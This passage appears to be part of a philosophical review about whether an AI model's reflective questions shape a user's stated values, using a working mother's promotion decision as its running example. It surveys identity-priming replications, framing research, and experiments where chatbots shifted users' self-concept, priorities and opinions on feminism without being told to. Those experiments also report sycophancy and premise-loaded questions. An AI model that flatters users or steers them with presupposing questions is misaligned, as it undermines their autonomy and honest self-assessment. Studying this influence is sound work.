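Making an identity salient temporarily raises its weight *w*. On the earlier scale from −10 to +10, suppose the woman's preference without identity is +2, and she thinks a committed professional would be at +10 and a devoted parent at −10. If each question gives its own role a weight of 0.3 and the other role none, she answers 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 = +4.4 to the career question and 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 10 = −1.6 to the parent question. At a weight of 0.1, the answers are +2.8 and +0.8, so she says yes either way. The parent question changes her answer to no only if the weight is above one-sixth.

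The model implies that she has a preference underneath her roles, but it is unclear what that preference would be. The promotion attracts her because she has a career and troubles her because she has children, so without either role she would hardly have a decision to make.

The experiments also don't test the model. Benjamin and colleagues assume it and use people's reactions to infer a group's norm. For example, some social scientists had argued that black American identity included a norm of impatience, but when the students became more patient, the researchers concluded that the norm favoured patience. They would have inferred a different norm from a different reaction.

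### Bankers and voters

Attempts to repeat two well-known identity experiments have had mixed results. In 2014, Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel Maréchal had 128 employees of a large international bank toss a coin ten times in private and report the results, knowing which results could earn them $20 each. Employees who had first answered questions about their leisure and everyday life reported winning 51.6% of the tosses, close to the 50% expected of honest people. Those who had first answered questions about their work at the bank reported winning 58.2%. If they reported their winning tosses truthfully, they lied about roughly one losing toss in six.

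In 2019, Zoe Rahwan, Erez Yoeli and Barbara Fasolo reported that the same questions did not make bankers in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region significantly more dishonest. Cohn and his colleagues replied that many banks had declined to take part, and that those that agreed may have had less to hide. Banking culture may also differ between places, in which case thinking about work would push bankers towards different norms. That explanation fits both results, but it explains little unless researchers measure the local norm separately and predict the effect from it.

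In the other experiment, Christopher Bryan and his colleagues (2011) asked some registered voters how important it was to them "to vote" in an election and others how important it was "to be a voter". In a study of 88 Californians before the 2008 presidential election, 82% of the first group voted, compared with 96% of the second. In a study of 214 people in New Jersey a year later, the figures were 79% and 90%.

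Alan Gerber and his colleagues (2016) tested the two phrasings on several thousand people before primary elections and found no advantage for the noun. Bryan's team objected that people may not care much about being a voter in a low-profile primary. Gerber's team then repeated the test before elections for governor and again found no advantage. In 2019, Bryan and two colleagues reanalysed the data and argued that the replicators' choices of design and analysis had hidden a real effect. Even if they are right, the effect depends too much on the election and the method of analysis to be a good basis for predicting how the woman would react to a noun.

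### Naming a role outright

In most of these experiments, the researchers reminded participants of an identity in passing and then asked about something else. The failed replications are reason to doubt that such reminders have large or dependable effects. An assistant that mentions the woman's job title early in a conversation may not influence her answer at all.

The career question and the parent question are more direct, because each names the role she should answer from. This can affect her answer even if she isn't susceptible to subtle cues, since she only has to understand the question. A judge asked what she thinks of a law "as a lawyer" and then "as a citizen" may well give different answers.

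For the same reason, it is less mysterious when a question that names a role gets a different answer. The woman can see the words "the parent you want to be" and object that she is more than a parent. She would find it harder to object to a survey about dormitory bathrooms, because she wouldn't know what it was for. But she may not object to the career question either, because it sounds reasonable and doesn't remind her that the assistant left out her other role.

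### Asking about the long run

An assistant that wanted to avoid naming a role might ask, "Thinking about the long term, do you stand behind this?" Asking about the future tends to favour what people think they *should* do over what they *want* at the moment, a conflict Max Bazerman and his colleagues have described. In a study of online grocery orders, Katherine Milkman, Todd Rogers and Bazerman found that customers ordered a larger share of foods they thought they should eat, such as vegetables, when delivery was further off. Rogers and Bazerman also found that people were more willing to support policies they thought they should support if the policies would take effect in the distant future.

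With vegetables and ice cream, it is fairly obvious which one a person thinks they should eat and which one they want. The woman, though, wants both the recognition and the evenings. She may also think that she should provide for her family and use her abilities, and that she should be there when her children go to bed. A question about the long term would lead her towards something she thinks she should do, but it might be either of these.

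Whether she looks forward or back also seems to matter. In 2006, Ran Kivetz and Anat Keinan found that people's regret about indulging themselves faded with time, while their regret about missing out on pleasure grew. Students looking back at a recent winter break tended to wish they had worked more, but those looking back at a break a year earlier tended to wish they had enjoyed themselves more. So asking her "Will this be good for you over the next ten years?" could favour the promotion, while asking about the same ten years with "Will you be glad of this when you look back in ten years?" could favour the evenings.

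Taking a long view doesn't necessarily reveal what someone endorses either. The woman could think she should take the job because her parents sacrificed a great deal for her education, and still not endorse living by that standard. If she answers a question about the future by repeating the standard, the assistant has learned what she feels obliged to do.

### Appealing to the real you

"Is this what the real you wants?" may prompt a moral judgment even though it seems to set aside roles and obligations, because in everyday speech people identify someone's true self partly by deciding what is good. *Identity, Personal Continuity, and Psychological Connectedness across Time and over Transformation*, by Urminsky and Bartels, describes research in which people judged that someone who changed from very cruel to very kind had revealed her true self, as if the kindness had been there all along.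 They saw changes for the worse as more like becoming a different person.

George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe (2014) showed that people's judgements about someone's true self depend on their own values. In one experiment, people read about Mark, an evangelical Christian who believed that homosexuality was wrong but was attracted to men. Given the same facts, liberals were more likely than conservatives to see the attraction as part of his true self.

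Urminsky and Bartels suggest another reason why improvement seems to leave a person intact: people expect and want to improve. Sarah Molouki and Bartels found that expected or desired changes disrupted people's sense of remaining themselves less than other changes did. On either explanation, a judgement about the true self includes a view about how a life ought to go.

Most of this research is about how people judge others, so it applies most directly to the assistant. If its designers think family matters more than rank, they may see the woman's hesitation about bedtime as an expression of her real self, while designers who admire ambition could see it as fear holding her real self back. Frankfurt's account avoids this problem in Mark's case because it depends on which desire Mark wants to act on, whatever his observers approve of.

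The woman's reliance on her own values is less worrying when she answers the question about herself, since endorsement is supposed to depend on them. But the phrase "the real you" implies that one of her two inclinations is false. If she cares about both her work and her evenings, she has to disown one of them to answer. She may then become surer of her yes than if the assistant had asked how much each mattered to her.

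### Talking about oneself with an AI model

A long conversation can also change how a person describes herself, even if no single question names a role. *Knowing oneself with and through AI* (2025) notes that a chatbot, like a diary, helps people put their story together, but it also asks questions and offers interpretations. This makes it more like another person helping to write the story.

In *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) looked for such an influence in 92 American adults. Each participant rated how well 20 traits, such as "cheerful", "organized" and "jealous", described them, from 0 to 100%. They then chatted for 5 to 15 minutes with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, in its default personality. Half chose a personal topic from a list, such as what they were most grateful for, and half chose an impersonal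 one, such as why cats are so popular on the internet. Afterwards they rated themselves again. The researchers also had the model rate itself on the same traits 100 times and used the average ratings as a measure of its personality.

People in the personal group differed from the model by about 21 percentage points per trait before the conversation and about 19 afterwards, a statistically significant change. The gap in the impersonal group shrank by less than 1 point, which was not significant. The personal topics therefore brought people about 1 point per trait closer to the model than the impersonal topics did. Longer conversations were weakly associated with larger shifts (a correlation of 0.245). Of the 46 people in the personal group, 33 said they had noticed no change in how they saw themselves.

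People in the personal group also became more alike, with the average difference between any two of them falling by about 5%. Li and colleagues' test of this change treated all 1,035 possible pairs as independent observations, but the pairs came from only 46 people, so the result is less certain than their test suggests.

It is also unclear whether the model's personality caused the shift. The model rated itself favourably, at 11% for "selfish" and 10% for "stingy", compared with participants' initial averages of 33% and 35%. Anything that made participants feel better about themselves would bring their ratings closer to the model's, and the personal topics included treasured memories and accomplishments they were proud of. Participants' average ratings on all eight negative traits fell after the conversations.

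Participants had initially rated themselves above the model on a few positive traits, so if they were copying the model, these ratings should have fallen. The averages for "loyal" and "affectionate" did fall slightly, but those for "generous" and "organized" rose slightly. These changes are too small to decide between the two explanations.

Everyone in this experiment talked to the same model, so the experiment could show only that the topic made a difference. A better test would give the model different personalities and see whether people moved towards the one they talked to. Nobody discussed the personal topics with a human or wrote about them alone. The researchers took their last measurement straight after the conversation, and they don't claim that the change lasted.

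They suggest that a system could sometimes ask, "Do you feel this conversation gave you a new perspective on yourself?" Since most of the personal group noticed nothing, many users would presumably say no even if they had changed. The experiment did not measure what anyone endorsed, though other studies have looked at people's stated values after AI conversations. But if a friendly conversation left the woman feeling a little more confident and enthusiastic, she might find it easier to say yes to a bigger job, and the assistant would have influenced her before asking whether she stood behind that choice.

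### One manufactured answer or two real stances

The woman might say yes whenever someone asks her to speak as a professional and no whenever they ask her to speak as a parent, however they phrase the question. Each answer would then be as stable as a settled stance should be, if we take it as an answer about one role. On this view, neither question created a stance, and the assistant's only mistake was to treat an answer about one role as her whole view.

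The finding that salience affects only people who identify with a role supports this reading. Ordinary experience supports it too, since many parents with demanding jobs could predict that they would answer the two questions differently.

In Benjamin and colleagues' model, a salient identity moves people towards a group's norm. If that is what happens here, the woman may say no because she thinks a good mother is supposed to, and yes because she thinks an ambitious employee is supposed to. Both answers could be stable without either being her own stance. She could ask herself whether she accepts those norms, but she might answer differently at her desk than at home.

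Even if both stances are hers, she can't take the job in one role and turn it down in the other. Shafir thinks that a person's choice should reflect "the wishes of the self as a whole". This could mean weighing the roles against each other, following the role that matters most to her, or not acting until both roles lead to the same choice. These rules can give different results. The assistant could ask her which rule to use, but it would still have to decide whether to ask her at work or at home.

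## What conversations with AI models do to stated values

An assistant can influence what someone says she values without naming a role. If it spends ten minutes helping the woman think before asking whether she stands behind the promotion, the conversation may already have changed what seems most important to her. Two recent experiments tested whether talking with an AI model changes people's values or opinions even when nobody has told the model to take a side.

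### A thinking partner that recommends nothing

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, had 200 American adults advise strangers on three real dilemmas from Reddit. Each dilemma sets someone's own interests against what they owe to others. In the first, which resembles the promotion case, someone has to choose between a better-paid, more senior job in another city and staying where their partner likes living. In the second, an 18-year-old wants to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wants him to study law. In the third, a 23-year-old who pays half his family's rent and looks after a younger sibling is about to move out.

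Participants worked through three dilemmas one at a time. For each, they read the dilemma, wrote at least 30 words of advice and filled in part of a questionnaire about their own values. They encountered AI material only during the second. Before writing their advice on it, 150 participants talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, 50 with each, and the other 50 read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations already in the dilemma.

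The researchers told all three models to be a "thinking partner" who helps people reason, "never telling them what to recommend and never settling it for them". The prompt named no values and told the models not to advocate any. Every conversation began with the same message, which asked for the main things worth weighing. Participants sent it by clicking a button, so nobody started by revealing a leaning that the model might agree with. They then typed whatever they liked and could move on after five messages or ten minutes.

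### Measuring which values come first

The questionnaire was similar to the 57-item one Yun and colleagues used. Each item describes a person, and participants rate from 1 to 6 how much that person is like them. Rahman and colleagues gave participants a different third of the items each time, so they could not repeat their earlier ratings.

They sorted the values into four groups: openness to change, self-enhancement (such as achievement and power), conservation (such as security and tradition) and self-transcendence (concern for others). The first two make up *personal focus* and the other two *social focus*. The main score is the difference between them:

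*score = (4 × openness + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (5 × conservation + 5 × self-transcendence) / 10*

Each group's weight is the number of items in it. Suppose the woman's average ratings are 4.5 for openness, 4.0 for self-enhancement, 4.2 for conservation and 5.0 for self-transcendence. Her personal side averages about 4.3 and her social side about 4.6, so her score is about −0.3, slightly towards the social side. If she rated every item one point higher, her score would stay the same, because it measures which values she puts first, not how highly she rates values overall.

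To estimate the effect of a conversation, the researchers compared changes in the score:

*effect = change in the conversation group − change in the reading group*

For example, if the conversation group's average went from −0.4 to +0.1 and the reading group's from −0.4 to −0.3, the effect would be 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 points. Both groups read dilemmas, wrote advice and answered questions about their values, any of which might change their answers. Subtracting the reading group's change removes the effect these tasks had on both groups.

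### A shift that was gone by the next task

With all three models, talking moved people towards personal focus:

| Model | Shift compared with the reading group | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.43 points | 0.51 |
| Claude | 0.38 points | 0.46 |
| Gemini | 0.31 points | 0.37 |

All three shifts were statistically significant, but the differences between the models were not. Every group started slightly on the social side, with averages between −0.29 and −0.47. If individual scores follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.4 points would raise the share of people who put personal values first from about a third to about half.

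Most of the shift came from self-enhancement, while participants' ratings of concern for others hardly fell. If the woman reacted similarly, she would care about her children as much as she had ten minutes earlier, but she would care more about success. If an assistant then asked whether she stood behind the promotion, she might say yes when she would not have at the start of the conversation, even if the question mentioned neither her career nor her children.

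After the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with a model, the differences from the reading group were between −0.06 and +0.08 points, and none was significant. About a third of the narrowing came from the reading group's score continuing to rise, and the rest came from the conversation groups' scores falling back. So people who had talked to a model no longer differed significantly from people who had only read, though they may not have returned all the way to where they began.

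Rahman and colleagues also had participants rate the AI on seven measures, including likeability, intelligence and the quality of its responses. Together, these ratings explained 7.5% of the variation in how far people shifted. This was not statistically significant, though a sample of 150 could miss a modest link. An assistant therefore can't take the woman's satisfaction with the conversation as a sign that it didn't change her priorities.

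### What might have moved them

The researchers compare their participants' values to a compass needle that a nearby magnet temporarily deflects. The comparison fits the view that reflection uncovers values, because a compass has a north to return to. In a preliminary study, 100 people got similar scores on different thirds of the questionnaire, with an average correlation of 0.79, which gives the comparison some support. But the shift would also fade if people worked out their answers from whatever was in mind, because a new dilemma would give them new things to think about. Even a stable ranking of broad values may not determine what someone thinks about a particular promotion.

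It is less clear why participants' stated values shifted towards personal focus. Rahman and colleagues point to earlier evidence that the outputs of commercial models reflect the priorities of Western, educated and wealthy populations, which include autonomy and achievement. Each model also gave very similar replies to different participants with the same dilemma, even though the participants' messages varied widely, so nearly everyone would have been exposed to any values the replies favoured. But the experiment had no model that favoured different values for comparison. Another possibility is that getting attentive help with a hard problem made people feel capable, much as the conversations in the self-concept experiment may have made people feel better about themselves.

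Participants also used words and ideas from the conversation in their own advice. Their advice shared more words with what the model had written to them than with what the same model had written to someone else about the same dilemma. Repeating the model's points in their own writing could have persuaded them (the "saying-is-believing" idea), but how much they borrowed did not explain how far their values shifted.

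The reading group is an imperfect comparison. People who talked to a model spent a median of 3.7 minutes longer on the second task than people who read, and they had to put their thoughts into words. The models could also bring up considerations that the fixed text left out. Any of these differences might have produced the shift, even if the model's choice of questions had no effect. If some people had written about the dilemma on their own for the same length of time, the researchers could have separated the effect of talking to a model from the effect of thinking for longer.

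Participants were also judging other people's dilemmas rather than their own. Someone advising a stranger won't lose any evenings to the job, and may think more abstractly than she would about her own life. The woman might be harder to influence because she has been thinking about her evenings for weeks, or easier because she would give the assistant more information to use. The researchers did not score which option people recommended, so we don't know whether those whose priorities shifted were any more likely to tell the stranger to take the job.

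### A conversation with no assigned side

In *The AI's Poker Face*, the experiment on feminism, the control group at least put its own views into words, but in a short recording, while the other participants talked for about ten minutes with GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired. Before and afterwards, all participants, who lived in the UK, rated feminism on a scale from 0 (has not gone far enough) to 10 (has gone too far).

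The researchers told the model very little. In the condition with no assigned side, they gave it the topic, limited the length of its replies and asked it to keep the conversation going. In the other two conditions, they added that it supported one position and should maintain it "if tenable", but did not ask it to persuade anyone. In the table, negative numbers are shifts towards "not far enough":

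| Condition | Average change | Estimated effect compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded own views | −0.22 | |
| Model with no assigned side | −0.54 | −0.37 |
| Model supporting "not far enough" | −1.13 | −0.96 |
| Model supporting "too far" | +0.18 | +0.38 |

The estimated effects are for someone who started at the midpoint of the scale, and all three are statistically significant. Even the model with no assigned side moved opinion more than a third as much as the model that supported the same direction. This shift is small, about 0.14 standard deviations of people's initial opinions.

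When the model had no assigned side, its effect depended on people's initial ratings. For each point closer to "too far" that someone started, the shift towards "not far enough" was 0.12 points larger. People who started at 8 shifted by an estimated 0.7 points compared with the control group, and people who started near 2 hardly shifted. It is as if the model favoured a rating of about 2 and drew people towards it. This pattern was weaker in an alternative analysis that accounted for the limits of the scale.

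The researchers suspect that training inclined the model in this direction. They also accept that there may be fewer good arguments that feminism has gone too far, or that people may have felt some pressure to sound progressive.

Even with "no assigned side", the model did more than ask questions. In 73% of these conversations, it brought in facts or examples that the participant hadn't mentioned. Across all three AI conditions, 47% of participants said they had learned something new. If someone changes her mind about feminism because she has learned a relevant fact, her view has not obviously been distorted. The woman's case differs here because the assistant knows less than she does about what her evenings are like.

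Participants' impressions were again a poor guide to how much they had changed. They found the model about as persuasive in all three conditions, although their opinions changed much more in one of them. The researchers also coded conversations for *sycophancy*, meaning the model flattered people or softened its disagreements until they no longer challenged anyone. Sycophancy was associated with more positive feelings and a stronger sense of agreement with the model, but not with a change of opinion. That last result is weak evidence because only about 40 of the 452 conversations were coded as free of sycophancy.

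### Questions that take something for granted

The researchers also looked for questions that "presuppose a specific premise is true, guiding the user to confirm it". In the promotion case, the assistant might ask, "What would it mean to you to finally get the recognition you deserve?" This presupposes that the woman lacks recognition, that she deserves it and that the job would bring it. She can answer at length without noticing that she has accepted all three premises.

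Such questions are sometimes fair. "Thinking of the career you have worked for" presupposes that she has worked for a career, and she has. A question is unfair when its premise is false or when she had not made up her mind about it. The researchers' code does not distinguish between these cases.

They used another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to code all 452 conversations, and compared its coding with that of two people on 19 of them. Both people found at least one presupposing question in all 19, and Gemini found them in 17. In most of those 17, the people judged that the questions mainly strengthened what the participant had already claimed. Such questions could therefore make someone's first answer firmer without changing its direction.

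These questions were significantly more common when the model supported "too far" than when it supported "not far enough", where the odds that a conversation contained one were 0.30 times as high. The condition with no assigned side fell in between and did not differ reliably from either. For example, if 95 in 100 "too far" conversations contained such a question, the odds ratios would imply about 90 in 100 with no assigned side and 85 in 100 for "not far enough". The researchers interpret the additional questions, hedging and changes of subject as signs that the model avoided arguing directly for a position it had difficulty defending.

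The evidence doesn't show that presupposing questions changed people's opinions. The model asked them most often in the "too far" condition, which moved people much less than "not far enough" did. The code also records only whether a conversation contained such a question, so one question in ten minutes counts the same as a dozen. The researchers did not assign the questions at random, so even a strong link with opinion change could have had another cause.

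### Persuasion that nobody asked for

In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) checked how often models use persuasive techniques in ordinary conversations. They took 40 Reddit questions about marketing, politics, mental health and general knowledge, and simulated 6,000 conversations in which AI models wrote both sides. The simulated users replied in 15 styles, such as asking for advice, venting or arguing. The researchers told the model to be persuasive in half of the conversations and gave it minimal instructions in the other half.

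When AI models were not instructed to persuade, all but three of their 7,657 replies contained at least one of 40 persuasion techniques. The most common was an appeal to logic, in 69% of replies, followed by framing, in 34%. By comparison, 63% of 372 popular Reddit comments on the same questions contained at least one technique.

These figures are less alarming than they sound. Giving any reason counts as an appeal to logic, so a model can hardly give useful advice without using one of the listed techniques. Poungpeth and colleagues acknowledge that finding a technique in a reply doesn't show that the reply is persuasive. No human users took part, so the study couldn't measure changes in anyone's opinion.

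The list of persuasive techniques includes getting someone to reflect. The models used this technique in about 21% of their replies when they had minimal instructions, but in only 4% when the researchers told them to persuade. Models apparently encourage less reflection when they are trying to persuade, which is mildly reassuring about assistants that ask reflective questions, though it doesn't show that the questions are neutral.

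The subject of the conversation also changed the models' approach much more than the user's style did. In conversations about mental health, the models offered encouragement in 53% of replies, compared with about 20% overall. If the woman's message sounded distressed, an assistant might encourage her before asking her anything. That could make her surer that she wanted the promotion or surer that she could turn it down, depending on what the assistant encouraged.

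### Instructions, comparisons and duration

Rahman and colleagues describe other experiments, in which Teng and others (2026) instructed a chatbot to shift people's moral judgements. The judgements were still different two weeks after a five-minute chat, while neutral chats produced no change. People found the persuasive chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the neutral one.

The neutral chats may seem to contradict the other results, but Rahman and her colleagues' description suggests that they were about something unrelated. A chat about another subject gives people no new considerations about the moral question. Talking about the question itself does, even if the model recommends nothing:

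| Experiment | What the researchers told the model to do | What the comparison group did | How long the effect lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Help people think without recommending anything | Read fixed AI text about the same dilemma | Gone by the next task |
| *The AI's Poker Face*, no assigned side | Discuss the topic and keep the conversation going | Recorded their own views | Measured only straight afterwards |
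| *The AI's Poker Face*, assigned side | Maintain one position if tenable | Recorded their own views | Measured only straight afterwards |
| Teng and others | Shift people's moral judgements | Had an unrelated chat | At least two weeks |

The experiments measured different things, so comparing them doesn't establish that deliberate persuasion lasts and undirected influence fades. Teng and others followed people's moral judgements, while Rahman's team measured broad priorities, and measured them again only after a new dilemma. Rahman's team did not ask participants again about the dilemma they had already discussed. Participants' general priorities could have returned to normal while their view of that dilemma remained changed.

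*The AI's Poker Face* briefly describes two more studies of models that favored one side. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) found that biased AI writing assistants changed people's attitudes without their noticing. Anthony Wise and colleagues (2025) found that an opinionated chatbot persuaded people more when its values matched theirs, and sometimes pushed them the other way when its values didn't. If undirected conversations also move people in opposite directions, those shifts would partly cancel out in the averages.

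### Why none of this shows manufacture

Participants in these experiments were never asked whether they endorsed their own desires. On the values questionnaire, people rate how much they resemble the people described, and a woman could answer that an ambitious person is very much like her while wishing she were less ambitious. An opinion about feminism is closer to a stance, but on society rather than on one's own desires.

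The experiments also can't show which answer deserves more trust. The shift in the score looks the same whether the conversation raised something important the person had overlooked or only made success seem important for ten minutes.

None of these studies varied only the wording of a reflective question, either. *The AI's Poker Face* comes closest, with two conditions in which the researchers' instructions differed only in which side the model supported. People at the midpoint ended up about 1.3 points apart. But the model also changed its evidence, its hedging and how far it engaged with people's reasons, so the gap can't measure the effect of its questions alone. The model was also supporting a side, so its questions weren't neutral.

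Researchers could do better by using a button like the one in Rahman's experiment, which set the exact wording of one message in a live conversation. They could set the wording of the reflective question in the same way, at the end of conversations about people's own dilemmas, and assign the career question or the parent question at random.

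## Testing autonomy by imagined reflection when answers depend on the question

An experiment of that kind would show what people say after each question. Many philosophers who write about autonomy care instead about what a person *would* accept if she reflected under suitable conditions, whether or not anyone asks her to. This is the *counterfactual reflection test*. It may still face the problem of wording, even though nobody has to ask the woman anything, because imagined reflection has to start somewhere and different starting points may lead her to different answers.

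### What Christman's condition requires

John Christman proposed a version of the test in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991). Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes its three conditions. In plainer words, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

- she did not resist the desire as it developed, or would not have resisted it if she had paid attention to how it was developing
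- her lack of resistance did not come from influences that inhibit self-reflection
- the reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception

Frankfurt's 1971 account depends only on how a person's desires fit together now, so it can count someone as autonomous even if her captors gave her both a desire and the wish to act on it. Christman also considers the person's history. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, he imagines a woman who is devoted to revolutionary activities only because someone kidnapped and tortured her, and she has forgotten this. If she would disavow her devotion on learning where it came from, her autonomy is in question, however committed she feels.

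In 1991, Christman required the person to accept the process that produced her desire, but his later version requires her to accept the desire itself, knowing about that process. Someone may think her parents were too strict and still be content with the character she ended up with.

Christman's requirement of acceptance is also weaker than Frankfurt's requirement of wholehearted endorsement. Christman requires only that the person not feel *alienated* from the desire. To feel alienated from a desire is to feel constricted by it, as though by an outside force, and to want to be rid of it. Someone with mixed feelings about her ambition is not alienated from it in this sense.

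Christman stated the test more fully in *The Politics of Persons* (2009), which Quante (2012) quotes and criticises in *Autonomous by default*. This version applies to a person's basic values and commitments. She must be competent to act on them and able to reflect on them. We then imagine her reflecting on a value at length, "over a variety of conditions", with an adequate description of how she came to have it and with nothing distorting her reflection. She is autonomous unless she would feel and judge that the value has no place in an acceptable story of her life.

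The reflection is hypothetical because people never examine most of their wants, and it would be harsh to conclude that the unexamined ones are not their own. Christman also thinks that the ability to reflect is not enough for autonomy, because a person might never use it and go on acting from traits that she would reject if she did.

A reviewer of *The Politics of Persons* finds the hypothetical version too weak, because someone who had never asked herself how to live could pass it. The reviewer also objects that it lets other people judge what she would accept, although Christman wants people to speak for themselves. An assistant that worked out what the woman would endorse on reflection and acted on it without asking her would be making that judgment for her.

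The reflection we imagine might also change the commitment it is meant to test. Christman describes someone who announces at breakfast that she has been reflecting on the value of her marriage. Even if she has decided that she is more committed than ever, her partner may be shaken, and Christman thinks self-examination can unsettle an individual in much the same way. A commitment might therefore fail the test only because examining it would weaken it. We would then be mistaking an effect of reflection (a hypothetical case of measurement reactivity) for a fact about the commitment.

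### Five prompts and three readings

The test is whether a person would accept a desire *d* on reflection, but her answer may depend on how the reflection is prompted. Let *Q* be the set of fair prompts, and let *E*(*d*, *q*) be 1 if she would accept *d* after prompt *q* and 0 if she would not. If *E*(*d*, *q*) is the same for every *q* in *Q*, the test has one answer. If it varies, we have to say which prompts count.

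Suppose that the woman knows how she came to want the promotion, is calm and has plenty of time. There are five fair prompts, and each would start her thinking about something different:

| Prompt | What she would think about first | Would she accept her desire for the promotion? |
|---|---|---|
| Career question | Her fifteen years of work | Yes (1) |
| Salary question | What the family could afford | Yes (1) |
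| Department question | What she would change if she ran it | Yes (1) |
| Parent question | The parent she wants to be | No (0) |
| Evening question | An ordinary Tuesday in the new job | No (0) |

Suppose also that she would accept the opposite desire, to turn the job down, whenever she would not accept this one. The test then has at least three readings:

| Reading | What a desire needs in order to pass | Wanting the promotion | Wanting to turn it down |
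|---|---|---|---|
| Some | *E* = 1 for at least one prompt | Passes | Passes |
| Every | *E* = 1 for all prompts | Does not pass | Does not pass |
| Most | *E* = 1 for more than half of the prompts | Passes, 3 of 5 | Does not pass, 2 of 5 |

On the "some" reading, both desires pass. One assistant could justify helping her apply by pointing to the career question, and another could justify talking her out of it by pointing to the parent question. The test gets easier to pass as the number of fair prompts grows, and almost any desire that has some reason in its favor would pass.

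The "every" reading has the opposite fault. If a desire passes, her acceptance of it is settled, or at least she would reach it from any fair starting point. But each additional prompt is another chance to fail. If she had a 90% chance of accepting a desire after any given prompt, and the chances were independent, she would accept it after every one of five prompts 59% of the time (0.9⁵) and after every one of twenty only 12% (0.9²⁰). Real answers are not independent, so the true figures would be higher, but a demanding enough list of prompts would leave most important decisions without a verdict.

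On the "most" reading, whether a desire passes depends on how we count the prompts. Suppose the woman has a son and a daughter, and we replace the parent question with one question about each child. If she would say no to both, the count is three to three and neither desire passes. If we also split the evening question into one about Tuesdays and one about Fridays, the count becomes four to three against, though nothing about her has changed.

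Weights could replace the count. If *w*(*q*) is the weight of each prompt and the weights add up to 1, her desire passes when

*Σ w(q) E(d, q) > 1/2*

The desire passes with a score of 0.6 if each prompt has a weight of 1/5, but fails with a score of exactly 0.5 if the three prompts about the job share half the weight and the two about home share the other half. One could weight each prompt by how often she is likely to face it, but then her desire for the promotion would become more her own if she spent more time at the office.

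Christman's phrase "a variety of conditions" suggests he wants something stronger than the "some" reading. Quante thinks the result must be stable across certain contexts and occasions, which leaves open which ones and how many.

The difficulty is less severe if we use Christman's own threshold. The woman could say no to the parent question without feeling that her ambition was alien to her and had to go. Her ambition might then pass his test after all five prompts, and so might her desire to turn the job down. That seems right, because nobody forced her to care about her work or her children. But if both desires can be autonomous, the assistant still doesn't know which of them she stands behind. Even if the test is good at detecting brainwashing, it may be of little use for detecting whether a question created her endorsement.

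The lower threshold does not remove the problem altogether, because whether she is alienated from a desire can still depend on how the prompt begins, even if she knows the same history either way. Suppose she wants the job partly to impress her father. If the prompt began with him, she might feel that she had been living by someone else's ambitions and want to be rid of this one. If it began with the work she has enjoyed for fifteen years, she might see her father's influence as the lucky accident that got her started.

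### Ranking options only where choices agree

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel propose a criterion close to the "every" reading in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008; final version 2009). They try to judge what is better for people whose choices depend on how the options are presented. They describe a choice situation as a pair (*X*, *d*), where *X* is the set of options and *d* is an *ancillary condition*, a feature of the situation that may affect the choice but should not matter to someone evaluating the options on the person's behalf. (Their *d* is a frame, not a desire.) They count *x* as better than *y* only if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available, whatever the ancillary condition.

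Bernheim and Rangel have to explain why wording belongs in *d* and not in *X*. If it belonged in *X*, "the promotion, considered as a parent" and "the promotion, considered as a professional" would be different options, and the woman would never contradict herself. They reply that if every detail of a situation counted as part of the option, each option would be available in only one situation, and we could learn nothing from her choices about any other. They suggest asking which features would remain if someone else chose for her. She would still lose her evenings if her husband made the decision, but the wording of the assistant's question would not remain.

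Bernheim and Rangel's ranking never cycles, even if the person's individual choices do. Suppose that she never stayed in her present job when she could apply for the promotion, never moved to another firm when she could stay, and never applied when she could move. If all three options were available, she could not choose any of them. They assume that people choose something from any finite set of options, so this cannot happen. But the ranking is often incomplete. The woman would apply after the career question and stay after the parent question, so neither option ranks above the other.

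An incomplete ranking can still be useful. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016), Bernheim describes someone who would accept between $3 and $5 for an object, depending on the frame. He concludes that the object is worth at least $3 and at most $5 to her, without trying to narrow the range. Similarly, suppose the woman would want a raise of at least $4,000 to take the job if the assistant asked about her career, and at least $15,000 if it asked about her children. She is better off with the job if the raise is $20,000 and better off without it if the raise is $2,000. But if the raise is $10,000, the criterion doesn't determine whether she is better off taking the job.

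The criterion also concerns what people choose rather than what they endorse. By this standard, a smoker who would take a cigarette however the choice was framed would be better off with it, even if she always wished she didn't want it. Testing endorsement would require using her answers to reflective questions instead of her choices, and those answers also depend on wording.

Bernheim and Rangel allow economists to ignore, or "prune," choices that people make when someone has confused or manipulated them. If pruning removed enough frames, the remaining choices might all agree, and the economist could take them as what the person really wanted.

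Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argue against this hope in "Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent" (2016). They use *preference purification* to mean trying to recover the preferences a person would have had without psychological errors. They think it assumes that everyone has an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, and that human psychology stops this agent from acting on them. Their counterexample is a cafeteria customer who takes whichever is at the front, cake or fruit. Even if we imagine him with perfect attention, memory, self-control and powers of reasoning, he might still feel more like cake when he sees it first. This would not be an error, so his reasoning would have nothing to correct.

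The same seems true of the woman. She makes no mistake in logic when she thinks about her career after someone mentions it, and she could reason perfectly from there. Bernheim himself came to doubt that people have "true preferences" for economists to recover. He thinks they probably combine the many things they care about only when they have to make a choice or answer a question. He also points out that economists often define mistakes as choices that conflict with true preferences, and then infer true preferences from the choices that are not mistaken.

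### Advisers who have lived every life

Some philosophers imagine a better-informed person instead of better prompts. According to *ideal-adviser theories*, what is good for someone is what a fully informed version of herself would want for her. The woman's adviser would know what it is like to run the department for ten years and what it is like to be home every evening for ten years. Even with this knowledge, her answer might still depend on the question.

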